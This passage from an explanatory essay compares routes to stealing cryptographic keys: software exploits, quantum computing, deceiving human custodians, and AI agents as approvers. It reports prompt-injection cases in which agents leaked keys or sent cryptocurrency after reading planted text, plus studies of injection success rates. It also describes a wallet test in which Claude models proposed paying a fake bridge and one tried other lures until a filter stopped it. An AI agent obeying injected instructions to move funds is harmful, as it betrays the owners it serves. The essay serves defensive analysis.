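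Exploiting a flaw is harder when the attacker has only the compiled program and not its source code. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), the best of three agents exploited the flaw in 20% of such tasks, the next in 6% and the last in none, although they found the flaws far more often. Manufacturers of hardware security modules normally keep their source code private, so these results are probably the better guide to an attack on a module.

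These figures leave out part of the cost of getting a key, because an intruder must also move from the flawed program to the machine that uses the key without being noticed. At DigiNotar, where defences were weak, this took 23 days. The broker's prices were for exploits that work reliably on a fully protected device, so cheap laboratory exploits do not mean those prices have collapsed.

The change is greatest for small organisations. Developing an exploit has a fixed cost, so attackers used to concentrate on software with many users. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI makes it worthwhile to attack small, poorly maintained systems too. A minor certificate authority or a company running its own signing server can no longer rely on obscurity for protection.

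### Calculating the key with a quantum computer

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from the public key, so an attacker would need neither a custodian nor a software flaw. Quantum computers store information in qubits, and current designs need large numbers of them to correct errors.

*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) tabulates estimates, published up to 30 September 2026, of what a quantum computer would need to break common types of key. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, the kind that signs the internet's root, would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the kind that protects most cryptocurrency, would take fewer than half a million qubits and a few minutes. Today's machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand qubits,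 so they fall short by a factor of roughly a hundred or more. The estimates assume an error rate of about one in a thousand operations across the whole machine.

The estimates are falling quickly. An earlier design for breaking the same RSA key needed about 20 million qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) puts the figure at 22,593 cat qubits, which suppress some errors by themselves.

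Designs that use fewer qubits can be harder to build, however. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses another design with fewer than 100,000 qubits. Each qubit would have to connect to ten others instead of four, and the machine would need nearly a month to break an RSA key. According to the paper, a machine with half a million qubits and simpler connections is more feasible to build.

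AI may also speed up this route. Żarski and colleagues describe a public contest to simplify a central step in attacking elliptic curves. By late July 2026, entrants had reduced a combined measure of the qubits and operations required to less than half that of the reference design, progress the researchers call partly AI-assisted. Replacement ciphers can also have mathematical weaknesses. The designers of HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, withdrew it in July 2026 after a published attack made its keys much easier to recover.

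An attacker who wants a key this year can't buy a suitable quantum computer at any price. An attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic can wait for one, but switching to quantum-resistant public-key methods protects later traffic. AES is in much less danger, because a quantum search for a 128-bit key would still need about 2^64 sequential steps.

### People can't be patched, but they talk

Software companies can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every customer, but nobody can do that for people. Training, for example, barely improved the Californian hospital staff's resistance to phishing.

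This difference could grow. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, many of them found by AI. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult period of adjustment. If they are right, attacking software will become more expensive, while attacking custodians will cost about the same. Organisations still have to install the fixes, though, and many are slow to do so.

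Another reason to go through people is that an attacker can try many organisations. One who only wants money may not care which exchange they rob. With three of seven custodians required, p = 0.05 and r = 0.2, one attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, but an AI that tried the same approach on 355 similar organisations would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. No human gang could maintain hundreds of patient false friendships at once, but AI could make this method, which romance-baiting scammers use, practical against custodians.

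The same numbers also support the best counterargument. Of those 355 attempts, about 280 would be reported. Police and security companies would have many reports to compare, and custodians elsewhere would soon hear what to look for. A failed attack on a server may leave only an unread log entry, but people who turn down a strange offer remember it and tell others, as two of the people who knew about Walker's spying eventually did.

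Owners can also change their keys once they learn of an attack, which deters slow theft from institutions much more than it deters a single large robbery.

Attackers can also combine deceit with intrusion, as they did at Ronin. They then need a person to do only something small, such as open a file, and the experiments suggest AI can get people to do this. Cheap exploits make each such action more valuable to the attacker. An AI adversary would probably try this combination long before it tried to persuade several loyal custodians to commit a crime.

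### Giving the approvals to AI agents

An organisation could try to remove the human weakness by having AI agents approve requests. An agent has no family to threaten and no debts to pay off. It can also read the technical data that Bybit's signers could not easily interpret, and it doesn't get bored. But an attacker can put text in an e-mail, a web page or any other document the agent reads, and the agent can mistake that text for instructions from its owner. This is called prompt injection.

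Early experience with AI agents holding keys has been poor. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, a system for running agents, lost private keys in under five minutes in early 2026 because of an instruction in an e-mail. The paper proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware so that a hijacked agent cannot copy them. The agent could still use them, which was the problem at DigiNotar. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a press report of a trader who, without getting the private key, used a message in Morse code to make the chatbot Grok send cryptocurrency from its wallet.

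How easily attackers can manipulate AI agents depends on the model and on the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Competitors could see the conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker often could not do.

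A 0.5% success rate is reassuring only if the attacker gets few tries. If attempts were independent, 139 of them would give an even chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.995^139 ≈ 0.5. Unlike with a human signer, an attacker can also rehearse on a copy, by using the same model through his own account. He can then use only the version that worked, so the real custodian's owner would see one attempt.

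By autumn 2026 human attackers were finding the best models hard to fool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from competitions for human attackers worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then used teams of AI agents to develop attacks. The agents shared notes on what had failed and built on one another's best attempts. They could reliably trick models that had seemed robust, and they succeeded more often when the attacking model was more capable.

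The attackers in this study only had to make a model take a random harmless action, so the results may overstate how easily it would approve a theft. Google had also disabled the protections it normally adds outside its Gemini models. Even so, the study is stronger evidence that an AI can outperform people at manipulating an AI approver than any yet available for human custodians.

AI approvers may also fail together. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gave two Claude models a wallet on a test blockchain and ten tasks each, six of which contained a lure. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake trading pool, but both proposed sending money to the same fake bridge (a service for moving assets between blockchains) described in the documentation they were given. The smaller model reported that it also tried to follow two other lures, and a safety filter stopped it. Twenty trials are too few to estimate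 a failure rate, but a threshold is supposed to prevent shared mistakes like this one.

Three copies of one model should therefore count as one custodian. Using models from different companies ought to help, but less than one might expect, because Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several companies' models and in 21 of the study's 41 scenarios.

Even if agents handle approvals, a person still chooses the model, writes its instructions and can replace it if it refuses a legitimate request. An attacker could deceive or bribe that person, and a court could order the company to change the instructions. Using agents therefore mostly moves the weakness to whoever administers them, and an attacker may need to compromise only one administrator instead of three signers.

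It is safer to let an agent block transactions but not approve them. An attacker who fools the agent then still has to fool the human signers, and the agent may notice something they cannot. It will sometimes block a genuine payment, so someone needs a slow and visible way to overrule it. Fixed rules also help because persuasion doesn't work on them. In the wallet experiment, a program that checked each transaction against set limits refused scripted versions of the two lures that had tempted the smaller model every time.

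### Which route suits which key

Software intrusion is probably the cheapest attack on keys that a networked machine uses automatically, such as the everyday signing keys of certificate authorities, log-in services and large exchanges. The intruder only needs to reach the machine that sends the requests, which AI is making cheaper, and doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Keys of this kind at small organisations look the most exposed.

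When a few signers control cryptocurrency by hand, as at Bybit and Drift, targeting the signers is probably the cheapest way to steal it. The attacker needs their approval only once, and the payment is final. A waiting period of several days would make such attacks less attractive.

A person who keeps the only key at home is vulnerable to both deceit and violence. Local gangs can use force, as they did in the French cases. A distant attacker, or an AI without human accomplices, would find deceit much easier. In both cases the owner is an easier target than the hardware wallet.

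When a company holds a recovery key, the easiest way to get it depends on who wants it. A government can serve the company with an order, as the FBI did with Microsoft. A criminal would do better to trick the customer into revealing a passcode, or the company's support staff into giving access to the account. If the company can't read the key, the customer is the only person either of them can target.

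When traffic is protected by forward secrecy, an attacker may have no custodian to persuade, because nobody keeps the old session keys. An attacker who has recorded the traffic can look for a stored copy of the messages at either end, or wait for a quantum computer that can break the key exchange.

It is hardest to say whether people are the easiest route to a key when the key is kept offline. Using the internet's root key takes several people and access to a guarded building, whereas one sailor could copy the Navy's key lists. Superhuman persuasion would matter most for offline keys, because intruders can't reach them over a network and someone has to handle them.
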